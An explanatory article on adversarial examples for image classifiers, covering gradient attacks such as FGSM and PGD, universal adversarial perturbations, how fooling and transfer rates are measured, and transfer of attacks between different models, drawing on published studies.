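# Universality and Transferability of Adversarial Examples

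## What an adversarial example is and how attacks are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the usual illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it "gibbon" after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The change that the attacker adds is called the perturbation. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that fools a model on most inputs, and a transferable adversarial example is one that also fools models it wasn't made for.

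Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) lists demonstrations in 2004 against linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fooled deep image networks and noticed that the same images often fooled other networks too. The first universal perturbations followed in 2016.

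### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. From that list the network computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the final label as

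$$C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i,$$

where $x$ is the image and $F(x)_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$. The label is simply the class with the highest probability. Every possible image gets some label, so the space of images falls into regions, one label to a region. The surface where the label changes is the decision boundary, and an attack is a short move across it.

In the threat model that Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) describe in *Adversarial Examples*, the attacker acts after training and can change only the input, not the network or its training data. The altered input must still look valid to a person, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) make this part of the definition in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Carlini and Wagner say that noise that a phone transcribes as a voice command is not strictly an adversarial example, because it does not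 resemble the original recording.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

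### Norms and budgets

"Slightly" needs a number. Researchers measure a perturbation $v$ with a norm, a formula for its overall size, and set an upper limit on it, the budget. Two norms dominate:

$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

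Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, a brightness value of 130 can end up anywhere from 120 to 140, and all 150,528 values in the image can change at once. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used this budget for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and a budget of 2,000 for $\ell_2$ attacks. Images in its test set have an average $\ell_\infty$ norm of about 250 and an average $\ell_2$ norm of about 50,000, so each budget is about 4% of the corresponding average norm.

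The two budgets still allow different changes. Moving every value of a 224 by 224 image by 10 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 3,880, well over the $\ell_2$ budget of 2,000. That $\ell_2$ budget does allow an attacker to change about 60 values by the full range, from 0 to 255, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

Papers also state budgets on different scales, which makes them easy to misread. Many researchers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 16/255 (about 0.063) is the same as 16 on the original 0-to-255 scale. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept to 16 or less in their later experiments because people see such a change as slight noise, if they see it at all. No norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large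 perturbation under either norm, but hardly any viewer would notice.

### Why tiny changes add up

A change of a few brightness levels can overturn a model's decision. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as "pockets" in the input space that random sampling would rarely hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation that applies even to a linear model.

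Suppose a model computes the score $w^\top x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ from 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight $w_i$ is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. A cat that scored 0.4 now scores −0.6, so the model answers "dog", though no input has moved by more than 1% of its range. If the attacker had picked each direction by coin toss, the changes would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.01.

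In general, with $n$ inputs, an average weight size of $m$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ (or its negative), and it shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The budget stays fixed as $n$ grows while the shift keeps growing. (How fast depends on the weights. If they shrink so that the weight vector keeps a length of 1, as in the example, the shift grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and not with $n$.)

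Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose almost linear components, which are easier to train. Their main evidence was that an attack derived from the linear picture works on deep networks. This is decent evidence, but it does not show that the picture is accurate in detail. A network built from piecewise linear parts divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network is more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one.

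So the network is not literally linear between the clean image and the adversarial one. Many small aligned changes can still add up to a large change in the output, because a function can bend often and still rise steadily. But a linear model does not predict every perturbation that works. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found some that point against the gradient at the clean image, where a linear model would predict no harm.

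### Three gradient attacks

For a deep network there is no single weight vector to read off, so the attacker uses the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ is its true label, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, which stay fixed. $J$ is the loss that training reduces; for classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one slope for each input value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and $\epsilon$ is the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The attack therefore moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, and it needs only one gradient computation.

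With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on the 0 to 1 scale, FGSM raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate on MNIST to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changing pixels by a quarter of the brightness range would be glaring in a photograph, but people can still read MNIST digits easily because they are nearly pure black and white. The panda image needed a much smaller change, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

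FGSM trusts the slope at the clean image for the whole distance. Kurakin and colleagues took small steps and measured the slope again after each one. Their method, now usually called iterative FGSM or I-FGSM, starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big\},$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping function pulls any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 brightness level, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 for a budget of 16. The gain is large when the attacker has the network in hand. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked the network ResNet-50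 with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The network mislabelled 49.2% of the FGSM images and 99.6% of the I-FGSM images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves a point that has left the allowed set around $x$ to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this projection is the same clipping as before, so the practical difference from I-FGSM is that Mądry and colleagues started from random points within the budget. They restarted PGD 100,000 times for each of several images, and the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that gradient-based attacks will not find perturbations with much higher loss than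 those PGD finds. Restarts cannot rule out isolated points with higher loss, however many are run.

All three attacks limit the size of the perturbation and do as much harm as possible within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that produces it.

### What the attacker knows and aims for

The attacker needs the network's parameters to compute these gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the internals of the victim model (the model they want to fool), while in a black-box attack they don't. For black-box attacks, Wiyatno and colleagues assume the attacker can observe the model's outputs, but Wang and colleagues include attackers with no access at all. NIST also has a "gray-box" category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

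A black-box attacker who can query the victim model can estimate the gradient from the returned probabilities, or locate the decision boundary from the labels alone. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the adversarial example on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then submit it to the victim. This requires no queries during the attack, but it succeeds only if the example transfers.

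An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one particular label $t$. FGSM or its iterative form becomes targeted when the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and steps to lower the loss. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They did this because ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes in its standard form, has many classes that are nearly alike, so an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Many papers call the model under attack the "target model", whether or not the attack is targeted.

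### Fooling rate and attack success rate

None of these attacks is certain to work on a given image, so researchers report a rate. They count it in different ways.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation, regardless of the true label. For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues use the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the victim model labels incorrectly. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies attacks on the audio input of models that also take video and text, uses a stricter version that counts only inputs the model got right before the attack.

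Suppose a classifier gets 8 of 10 clean images right, and an attacker then perturbs all 10.

| Images | Before the attack | After the attack | Label changed? | Wrong after the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 3 | right | right | no | no |
| 2 | wrong | same wrong label | no | yes |

The fooling rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The attack success rate against the true label is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Among the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, the success rate is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. An attacker who did nothing would score 0%, 20% and 0%. The fooling rate can also be higher than the success rate against the true label, because an image that goes from a wrong label to the right one counts only towards the fooling rate. For untargeted attacks, the three figures agree whenever the classifier makes no mistakes on the clean images.

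This matters most for victim models with poor clean accuracy. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, replacing I-FGSM with the stronger attack VMI-FGSM, both computed on ResNet-50, raises the success rate against the network Visformer from 14.4% to 54.5%. Against an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, the same switch raises it only from 39.7% to 41.9%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so a good part of that 40% is probably error the network would make without any attack.

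The name of a rate does not reliably indicate what it measures. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, reports a "fooling rate" that counts errors against the true label among images the model originally classified correctly. For untargeted attacks, both kinds of rate count all mistakes equally. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) criticizes this because a change to a visually similar class scores the same as a change to an unrelated one. For a targeted attack, the natural measure is the share of inputs that receive the label $t$, which is harder to achieve than just any error when there are more than two classes.

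So far, each perturbation has been applied to one image and one network, but the one in the linear example can affect others. It depends only on the weights, so it lowers the score of every picture by 1, and the model then labels every cat picture that scored below 1 as a dog. It would also lower the score by 0.5 in a second linear model with weights of the same size, three quarters of which have the same sign as the first model's. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, so experiments must test whether the same perturbation works on other inputs and whether the same adversarial example works on other models.

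## Universality, or one perturbation for most inputs

The single perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016 changed a deep network's label for most of the photographs they tried. For a classifier $C$ and a distribution $\mu$ of images, a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) in their sense is a vector $v$ with

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(C(x+v)\neq C(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

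The first condition is the budget, here written $\xi$. The second sets a minimum fooling rate by requiring that an image picked at random from $\mu$ changes its label with probability at least $1-\delta$. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, call a vector that meets both conditions "(ξ, δ)-universal".

The attacker chooses $v$ before seeing the image to be attacked, whereas an image-specific perturbation is computed for a given image. Attacking a new image with $v$ only requires adding $v$ to it, without computing a gradient or accessing the network again.

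The parameter $\delta$ sets how many inputs count as "most". With $\delta = 0.2$, the perturbation must change the predicted label for at least 80% of inputs. It need not work on every image, although *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) loosely defines a UAP as one that can be added to "any image". Its success can also vary between classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a fooling rate of 80% could mean that the perturbation always works on 800 classes and never works on the other 200.

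Universality is defined relative to a distribution of images, $\mu$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took $\mu$ to be natural images, in practice ImageNet photographs. A perturbation that is universal for those photographs may not fool the classifier on X-rays or line drawings. The definition also involves only one classifier, so a perturbation that satisfies it need not fool another.

Without the budget, the second condition would be easy to meet. A large enough $v$ would obscure the image, so all inputs to the network would be nearly the same and nearly all would get the same label. Meeting the condition with a small $v$ is harder. On CaffeNet, random vectors with an $\ell_2$ length of 2,000 changed the labels of only 10% of the validation images, while a universal perturbation of that length changed about 85%.

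### Building the perturbation one image at a time

The original algorithm starts from $v = 0$ and works through a set $X$ of sample images.

1. Take the next image $x_i$. If $C(x_i+v)$ already differs from $C(x_i)$, leave $v$ alone and move on.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push that takes the perturbed image over the decision boundary: $$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \ \text{ such that } \ C(x_i+v+r)\neq C(x_i).$$
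3. Add the push to $v$ and project the result back into the budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this means clipping each value to between $-\xi$ and $\xi$. For an $\ell_2$ budget it means shrinking $v$ if it is too long.
4. After a full pass through $X$, measure the fooling rate on $X$. Stop if it has reached $1-\delta$, and otherwise start another pass.

Nobody can solve step 2 exactly for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated it with DeepFool, an earlier attack by three of them. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point. It estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between the scores' gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes.

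Three points in a plane are enough to illustrate the whole procedure. They represent pictures of a cat, a bus and a cup, and are far enough apart that each has its own section of the decision boundary to cross. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 3, so $v$ can change each coordinate of a point by at most 3, and the target fooling rate is 60%. A point that reaches a boundary counts as having crossed it.

| Image | Its label changes once it has moved | $v$ before | Smallest extra push | $v$ after projection |
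|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 to the right | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Bus | 1 to the left, or 2 up | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Cup | 4 up | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 3) |

The clean bus is closest to the boundary on its left, but pushing left would undo the cat's misclassification. By the time the algorithm reaches the bus, $v$ has already moved it 2 to the right, so the left boundary is 3 away and the upper one only 2. The algorithm therefore pushes up, and the cat stays misclassified. Adding the three image-specific perturbations would have given (2, 0) + (−1, 0) + (0, 4) = (1, 4), which clips to (1, 3) and changes only the bus's label.

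The cup needs a move of 4, which exceeds the budget. The final $v$ of (2, 3) changes two labels out of three, or 67%, and the algorithm stops. With a target of 100%, it would run forever, because each pass would skip the cat and the bus, push the cup up by 1, and then clip $v$ back to (2, 3).

On real images, a new push can also undo earlier successes, which is one reason for making several passes. In the audio version that Vadillo and colleagues used, an update is kept only if it raises the fooling rate on $X$, and the search ends after at most five passes. The original algorithm stops at the first $v$ that reaches the target fooling rate. A better $v$ may exist, so the fooling rate of the one it finds is a lower bound on the highest rate achievable within the budget.

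### The 2016 experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on six ImageNet networks. $X$ contained 10,000 training images, about ten per class. They added each perturbation to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, none of which had been used to compute it. The budgets were again 10 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2,000 for $\ell_2$. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

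| Network | $\ell_\infty$, on $X$ | $\ell_\infty$, validation | $\ell_2$, on $X$ | $\ell_2$, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| CaffeNet | 93.1 | 93.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 84.5 |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, fooling rates on the validation set range from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The ranking of the networks depends on the norm. VGG-16 is among the hardest to fool under $\ell_\infty$ but the easiest under $\ell_2$, so comparing the networks' vulnerability makes little sense without naming the budget.

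These networks come from papers published between 2014 and 2016, and the figures are out of date. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, kept the $\ell_\infty$ budget and the 10,000 training images and reached 97.81% on VGG-19. In their comparison of attacks, the original algorithm also did worse than it had in 2016, scoring 74.77% on VGG-19, 55.01% on GoogLeNet (down from 78.9%) and 57.36% on ResNet-152 (down from 84.0%). Different copies of the networks or a different stopping point could explain the gap. The exact 2016 rates are therefore uncertain, but the existence of universal perturbations isn't, since other methods find stronger ones on the same networks.

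Recent work studies other kinds of model. *LAMP* (2026) computes universal perturbations for models that take several images together with text. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) attacks a 3D vision model and cites recent findings that perturbations designed for convolutional networks, such as the six above, have limitations on vision transformers. The 2016 percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to either kind of model.

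### Why unseen images matter

The validation column is the evidence for universality. The definition concerns the whole distribution, and an attacker who prepares $v$ in advance needs it to work on images that don't exist yet. Fooling the 10,000 images in $X$ is not enough to show that it will, because the attacker can adjust 150,528 numbers, which might be enough to find a vector that works only on those images.

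The logic is that of ordinary machine learning, with the roles changed. In training, the images are fixed and the network's parameters vary to reduce the average loss. Here the network is fixed and $v$ varies. In most later attacks the parallel is exact: Zhang, Xu and colleagues write the standard problem as

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\,x_i+v,\,y_i),$$

where $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the frozen parameters and $y_i$ the label that the network gives the clean image $x_i$. It is training with the sign reversed. The perturbation can overfit just as a network can, and the remedy for checking is the same, namely a held-out test set.

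In the 2016 table, the gap between $X$ and the validation set never exceeds 2.4 percentage points, so there is hardly any overfitting with 10,000 images. Sampling error is also small, at a few tenths of a point with 50,000 test images. But the validation photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so they only test generalisation within ImageNet. The paper's only evidence beyond ImageNet is a handful of phone pictures.

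Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced $X$ to 500 images, fewer than one per class, and still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. They attributed this to correlations between the decision boundaries around different images. In the comparison by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, however, the original algorithm with 500 images had a fooling rate of only 15.91% on GoogLeNet, not far above the 10% that random vectors reached on CaffeNet. Their own method reached 88.07% with the same number of images. So 500 images contain enough information for a strong universal perturbation, but the original algorithm extracted it poorly.

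A perturbation fitted to too few images overfits to them. *Semantic Router* (2025) studies single perturbations that hijack the output of models for images and text. A perturbation fitted to 10 images worked almost perfectly on those 10, but in the hardest setting for the model LLaVA, it worked on only 10% of new images. Fitting it to 50 images raised that to 95%. The test set had only 20 images, so these rates represent 2 and 19 successes, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

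The number of training images may matter more than their content. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports fooling rates for different sets of training images. With the texture scale set to 1, a single image gave 19.85% and 100 images gave between 22.90% and 25.77%. A thousand images from a single class gave 78.98%, and a thousand images from a thousand classes gave 80.30%. If the perturbation relied on peculiarities of the training classes, the single-class version should have done much worse.

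### Many perturbations, few labels

The perturbation the algorithm finds depends on the order of the images in $X$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled $X$ five times, obtained five perturbations for GoogLeNet and compared each pair by its normalised inner product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The inner product did not exceed 0.1 for any pair. They concluded that universal perturbations are diverse, though they noticed that the five looked alike.

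Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, draw the opposite conclusion. They also found that repeated runs gave similar-looking patterns, and they doubt that an inner product between pixel values is the right measure of similarity. Their own results support this doubt, because universal perturbations keep part of their effect when shifted sideways, even though a shifted copy of a fine pattern can have an inner product near 0 with the original. Also, two unrelated random vectors with 150,528 entries typically have an inner product of about 0.003, so a pair close to the 0.1 limit would be far more similar than chance would explain. The five perturbations may therefore exploit the same weakness even though they are different vectors.

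The labels assigned to perturbed images are even less varied. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ whenever the perturbation sent most images of class $i$ to label $j$. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all of them pointed to one label, which they called dominant. The algorithm isn't designed to produce dominant labels, since each step only pushes an image toward the nearest boundary. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) also found dominant labels on the photograph collection VOC2012.

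Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so that a push in almost any direction ends up in one. Vadillo and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts one-word voice commands into 12 classes. "Left" or "unknown" was dominant for nine of their ten perturbations. They then fed the network a million random inputs, and it labelled them all "silence", which was never dominant. This is only moderate evidence against the guess, because it concerns one small audio network and random noise reveals little about the space close to real recordings.

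Giving the network the perturbation alone, with no recording or picture underneath, provides a better clue. Vadillo and colleagues found that the network confidently assigns it to the dominant class, and *FG-UAP* (2022) found the same match on images between the perturbation's own label and the most common wrong label. Zhang (2021), in *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack*, accordingly calls the dominant label a "pseudo-target class", because the optimisation produces a target that the attacker didn't choose. The dominant class can change. When Vadillo and colleagues barred "left", "unknown" became dominant in nine runs out of ten, and when they barred both, "up" usually did.

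Dominance also limits the fooling rate, because the perturbation pushes inputs toward a class that some of them already belong to. In the audio experiment, the perturbations hardly ever changed the labels of such inputs, and leaving out the dominant classes raised the average fooling rate from 37.94% to 41.68%. One dominant class has a negligible effect among 1,000 classes but not among ten or twelve, so fooling rates from small and large label sets are not directly comparable.

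### Degrees of universality

Park and colleagues note that there is "no natural cutoff" for the success rate that makes a perturbation universal, and that the choice depends on context. A perturbation that works on 30% of images is weak by the standards of 2025, but it is still far more effective than random noise. A description of a perturbation as "universal" is therefore incomplete without its success rate, its perturbation budget and the images used to compute it.

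Average fooling rates also hide large differences between classes. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed a separate perturbation for each ImageNet class and called the attack "semi-universal". The attacker has to know the class of the clean image to pick the perturbation. On VGG-16 the fooling rate averaged 46%, but it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

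Restricting a perturbation's effect to certain classes is harder than letting it spread to all of them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, wanted to fool a network on 5 of the 100 classes in the image collection CIFAR-100 and leave the other 95 alone. When they optimised on the 5 classes only, accuracy on those fell from 65.2% to 2.0%, but accuracy on the other 95 also fell, from 70.4% to 16.8%. They had to add a second loss term that penalised damage to the other classes. This kept accuracy on the 95 at about 53% but weakened the attack on the chosen 5, where accuracy was about 16%. They concede that such a perturbation is, strictly speaking, no longer universal.

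A targeted universal perturbation must send most images to one label $t$ that the attacker chooses. The second condition of the definition then becomes $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}(C(x+v)=t)\ge 1-\delta$, and Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) call this probability the targeted fooling ratio in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*. Targeted and untargeted attacks differ less than they seem to, because an untargeted perturbation already sends most images to a few dominant labels, though the attacker doesn't choose them.

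Perturbations also differ in how many images they are optimised over. Park and colleagues optimised targeted perturbations over $K$ images at a time, on a ten-class version of ImageNet. $K=1$ gives an ordinary image-specific perturbation, and large $K$ gives a universal one. To see how the perturbations change in between, they built training sets in which the perturbation was the only clue to the label. They perturbed each image towards a randomly chosen class and labelled it as that class. They then trained a new network on each set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images, where guessing would score 10%.

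| Images per perturbation ($K$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

Image-specific perturbations thus carry a good deal of information about what the classes really look like to a network, while universal ones carry little. Most of this information is lost as the number of images per perturbation grows from 8 to 32. The recognisable shapes typical of universal perturbations, such as a bird's head in a perturbation towards "bird", become obvious only from about 64 images.

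Narrowing the range of images has much less effect than reducing their number. The new network's accuracy was 23.2% on perturbations optimised over images of all classes, 23.9% on those optimised over many images of one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% on those optimised over a single subclass, such as one breed of terrier. By this measure, a perturbation optimised over a single subclass is much closer to a fully universal one than to one made for a single image.

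## Transferability, or one adversarial example for several models

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model other than the one on which the attacker computed it. Let $f$ be the surrogate model, $g$ the victim model and $x$ an image with true label $y$. The attacker uses $f$ alone to compute a perturbation $v_f(x)$ for this image. The resulting adversarial example transfers from $f$ to $g$ if

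$$g(x)=y, \qquad f(x+v_f(x))\neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x+v_f(x))\neq y.$$

The condition $g(x)=y$ rules out images that the victim gets wrong without any attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia et al., 2023) omits this condition from its formula and requires only that the victim errs when the surrogate does. For a targeted attack, both models must output the label $t$ that the attacker chose.

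The perturbation $v_f(x)$ can be different for every image and need not work on any other. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that whether a given example transfers depends only on the decision boundaries of the two models. Suppose a photograph crosses the surrogate's boundary after moving 2 units in some direction, and the victim's after 3. A perturbation of length 2.5 in that direction fools only the surrogate, while one of length 3.5 fools both. With real models, moving in one direction can cross a boundary more than once. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved one image steadily along the gradient of the network VGG-16 and recorded the labels that another network, ResNet-152, gave it. The label went from right to wrong and back several times, so the perturbation sizes that fooled ResNet-152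 formed four separate intervals.

### The transfer rate and its denominator

Researchers summarise transfer between two models as a rate over many images, each with its own perturbation, but they disagree on which images to count. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 images, of which both models classify 900 correctly. The attack fools the surrogate on 800 of those 900, and 400 of these 800 adversarial examples also fool the victim.

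| Denominator | Calculation | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Images that both models classify correctly | 400 / 900 | 44% |
| Adversarial examples that fool the surrogate | 400 / 800 | 50% |

Gu and colleagues use the 50% convention and call the result the "fooling rate", although their glossary defines that term as the share of images the victim misclassifies. Liu and colleagues use the 44% convention, since they started from images that all their models classified correctly. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compares 18 image classifiers, divides by all the adversarial examples generated, including those that failed on the surrogate.

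The numerator also varies. Some studies count every perturbed image the victim misclassifies, even if the surrogate classified it correctly or the victim had already misclassified the original. In the example, this could add as many as 200 images to the count and raise the rate to as much as 60%.

Dividing by the number of successes on the surrogate can also make a weak attack look strong. If an attack fools the surrogate on only 10 of 1,000 images and 9 of those fool the victim, its transfer rate is 90%, but an attacker would succeed on less than 1% of the images. This transfer rate is useful for measuring how much two models' errors overlap, but the success rate over all attacked images better measures the danger to the victim.

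### How far apart the two models are

A surrogate and a victim can differ in random seed (the random starting point of training), training set, architecture, learning technique or task, usually ordered in that way from the smallest difference to the largest. Yuan and colleagues rank three kinds of transfer from easiest to hardest: to a network with different training data, to a different architecture, and to a different task. The early experiments only partly support this order.

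Szegedy and colleagues list new initial weights among the changes that their adversarial examples survived, but every result they report for new weights also involves another change. They tested a change of training set more cleanly, by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two small networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network with the same layer sizes as one of these on the other half. They then computed the smallest perturbations that fooled each network on the test digits, and tested the other two networks on the perturbed digits. They repeated the test with the same perturbations enlarged from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1. The table gives each network's error rate on the digits perturbed to fool each of the others.

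| Difference between surrogate and victim | Smallest perturbations | Enlarged perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes only | 26.2% and 6.3% | 98% and 96% |
| Training half only | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Both | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| (Random noise of similar size) | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Compared with the networks' error rate of about 2% on clean test digits, the smallest perturbations hardly transferred between training halves, as one would expect when perturbations stop just past the surrogate's boundary. The enlarged perturbations transferred well, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Changing the training data reduced transfer far more than changing the layer sizes did, the reverse of Yuan and colleagues' order. However, the experiment involved only three small networks, and changing layer sizes is a mild change of architecture.

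In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues exchanged adversarial examples among six MNIST models. Some of the resulting error rates are not evidence of transfer. For example, a heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples made on a network with two hidden layers, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the clean training digits.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to other learning techniques. Besides deep networks they used:

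- logistic regression, which is a linear model followed by a softmax
- support vector machines, which place a linear boundary as far as possible from the training examples
- decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no thresholds
- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image

They first trained five models of each type on five separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between the logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between the deep networks. Transfer was weaker within the other three types.

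They then trained one model of each type on all 50,000 training digits and tested every pairing of source and target model. Support vector machines misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and decision trees misclassified 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which technique, including its own, produced the examples. A vote among all five models gave little protection, since examples made on logistic regression still fooled it 44.14% of the time. The perturbations made on decision trees averaged about 1% in size, against 11.5% for the rest, so low error rates on those examples do not show that decision trees are poor surrogates.

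Adversarial examples can transfer between models trained with different learning techniques, but the rate varies so much that it is hard to predict from the difference in technique alone. Logistic regression and support vector machines are different techniques, for example, but both models are linear. Adversarial examples transfer from the first to the second nearly as often as between two logistic regression models, and far more often than between the two deep networks with the lowest transfer rate.

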